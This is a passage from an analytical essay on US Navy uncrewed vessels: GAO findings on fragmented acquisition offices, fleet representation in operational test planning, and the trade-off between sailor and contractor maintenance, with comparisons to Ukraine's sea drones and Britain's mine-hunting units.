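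Officials told GAO that nobody had formally settled who was responsible for what, which caused confusion and waste. GAO had reported the same complaint in 2022. The Navy had also finalised the requirements for its largest surface and underwater vehicles early, which makes it harder to change a design after sailors have tried it.

These findings draw on many interviews and are good evidence of how the offices worked, but weaker evidence that a different structure would have produced better vessels, since some of the delay may have come from difficult engineering problems. They describe the Navy as it was in early 2025. The Navy accepted the recommendations orally, and GAO now writes that later changes "may address" them. Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach* reported in June that the Navy had still not fully carried them out.

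In 2025 the Navy put the buying of uncrewed systems under one executive. In August 2026 it created a portfolio manager with authority over requirements and budgets as well as buying. In its announcement, carried in Seapower Magazine's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), the Navy describes this as a correction after "years of fragmented requirements, resourcing, and acquisition practices", which concedes much of GAO's diagnosis. The manager now buys the systems, while the centre at Little Creek works out how to use them and sends test results back.

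The new structure has not yet ended the turnover in senior leadership. Christopher Miller, the acting manager, reports to William Toti, who is performing the duties of under secretary. Toti works for Hung Cao, the acting secretary. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center* lists four organisations that previously handled parts of this work, including an executive office that it calls "short-lived".

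Miller is also the Navy's chief buyer of surface warships, according to the same article. GAO had complained that uncrewed systems lose out to traditional ships when money is short. Because he is in charge of both, Miller could settle such disputes quickly, but he could also favour the traditional ships.

Nobody outside the Navy can yet tell whether any of this helps a sailor with a faulty vessel. A useful measure would be the time between an operator's fault report and working new software aboard, but the Navy has not published that figure. The centre had been open for only a few weeks when Seahawk's carrier deployment was confirmed.

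### Who plans the tests

An operational test is supposed to show how equipment performs when ordinary sailors use it in realistic conditions. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) examined who serves on the teams that plan these tests. It covered nine programmes for crewed ships and submarines, so its results apply to uncrewed vessels only by analogy.

Under Pentagon policy, the planning team should include users, but neither the Pentagon nor the Navy has specified who counts as a user. Submarine programmes worked fairly closely with the fleet, while several surface programmes involved it little or not at all. Test officials told GAO that the Navy's older methods could show that a ship met specifications written years before, even if it did not meet the fleet's needs.

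The users of an uncrewed vessel are easy to overlook because none of them is aboard. In a hypothetical test, a vessel passes by detecting a speedboat two miles away in clear weather. An operator from the Gulf would have asked for the test to include 30 fishing boats and a jammed radio, and a mechanic would have asked how long it takes to reach the camera's connector.

GAO recommended that the Navy ensure regular places for fleet representatives on these teams, and the Navy disagreed. Officials from the test force and from Caudle's headquarters had told the auditors that they already represented the people who fight. GAO replied that fleet organisations know current threats first-hand. The Navy did promise that its next test manual would recommend inviting fleet representatives, which narrows the disagreement, but a programme office that is behind schedule can ignore a recommendation. GAO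 still listed its recommendation to the Navy as open in April 2026.

The Navy's position has some merit, because testers need independence and fleet representatives may want new equipment so badly that they accept its faults. Officials in Caudle's headquarters told GAO that fleet members could argue for fielding a limited system early. Recording who accepted which fault seems a better response to that risk than keeping users out.

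It was the Navy's second refusal of this kind. In December 2025, GAO had asked the services to add a process for ongoing user feedback to their test plans. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Navy was the only branch to reject the idea.

Late tests also leave sailors to discover a ship's limits for themselves. The carrier Gerald R. Ford began its main operational tests in August 2022 and may not finish them until fiscal 2027, because it keeps deploying. The Navy may also lose its best means of testing automated defences at close range, a retired destroyer in poor condition that it steers by remote control while missiles fly towards it. The Navy agrees that it needs a replacement but has no firm plan for one. Its simulations of missile defence also depend on data from such tests.

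### Sailors or contractors

A navy can train its own people to maintain uncrewed vessels or pay the companies that build them. The first argument for paying the companies is that their engineers, who wrote the software and see faults from every customer, may recognise in minutes a problem that would puzzle a sailor for days. Designs also change faster than the Navy can rewrite a course. Three builders share the September order, so sailors may have to learn three sets of machinery. Finally, the Navy already has thousands of unfilled posts at sea.

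Companies are also doing some of the teaching. In the summer of 2026, students at the US Naval Academy launched uncrewed craft from 100-foot (30-metre) training boats for the first time. Industry staff gave them hands-on instruction on the equipment, according to the War Department, the Pentagon's current name for itself. Companies know their own new machines best, but they have little reason to dwell on how those machines fail.

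The main objection is that in war a civilian engineer may refuse to travel to a port under missile attack, or her employer's insurer may forbid it. In an invented example, a vessel develops 20 faults a year. A company team can fix any of them in one day once it arrives. Sailors at the port can fix 16 of them, taking two days for each, but need the company for the other four. The table shows how many days the vessel is out of action if the faults occur one at a time.

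| Where the company team is | Company does all repairs | Sailors repair what they can |
|---|---|---|
| At the same port | 20 days | 36 days |
| Four days away | 100 days | 52 days |
| 30 days away, in wartime | 620 days | 156 days |

The company is the better option only when its team is based at the port. In the wartime case, fixing one year's faults without sailors would take well over a year.

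The sailors' figures depend on what the contract allows them to do. A navy can own a vessel without owning the program that reads its fault codes, the password that clears them or the right to change its software. If locked software limits the sailors to fixing four of the 20 faults, the wartime figure rises from 156 days to 504. Access to the logs matters too, because an officer who can't see them has to rely on the company's account of how often the vessel fails. The best time to buy these rights is before placing the order, while several companies are still competing for it, because afterwards only the chosen company can sell them.

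Skill takes the longest to lose. Sailors who watch contractors do every repair get no practice, much like the plant operators Bainbridge described, and in ten years none of the chiefs will have practised enough to teach the recruits. The US Navy has already had this problem with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship with a small crew. The Navy relied on contractors for much of the ship's routine maintenance, then began moving some of that work back to sailors.

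Sailors should therefore handle whatever stops a vessel from sailing, and companies should handle rare faults and new software. The robotics rating makes sense under this arrangement only if the Navy buys the manuals and passwords its specialists need along with the vessels.

### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine's experience complicates GAO's argument for central control. Its sea drone programmes developed in separate organisations: the Security Service developed the Sea Baby, a military intelligence unit used the Magura, and the navy formed its own brigade for uncrewed vessels in 2023. In 2024 the country also created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems. This arrangement was arguably fragmented, but these organisations drove much of a larger fleet out of Crimea.

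One likely reason is that each service kept its operators close to the people who designed its boats, so the designers could respond to a complaint from one raid by changing the boat before the next. In the US Navy, different offices wrote the requirements, found the money, bought the vessel and tested it. The American problem may therefore be the number of offices between a sailor and a programmer, more than the number of organisations. Maintenance was also easier for Ukraine because many of its boats never came back. Separate services may also duplicate work, and a mechanic trained on one boat may be little use on another.

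The Royal Navy's Mine and Threat Exploitation Group is organised around one job. It brings together divers and the crews of uncrewed mine-hunting craft, so its sailors become experts in mines who use robots as tools. They are well placed to judge whether a sonar label makes sense. Organising crews this way would suit a general-purpose medium vessel less well, because its job changes with the containers on its deck.

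Britain has also learnt that a shortage of people can stop an uncrewed programme. In 2023 it bought an offshore supply ship to carry mine-hunting drones, renamed it Stirling Castle and gave it to the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, whose sailors are civilians. The auxiliary did not have enough sailors to keep the ship running, so it stayed in port until the Royal Navy took it over and crewed it in 2025.
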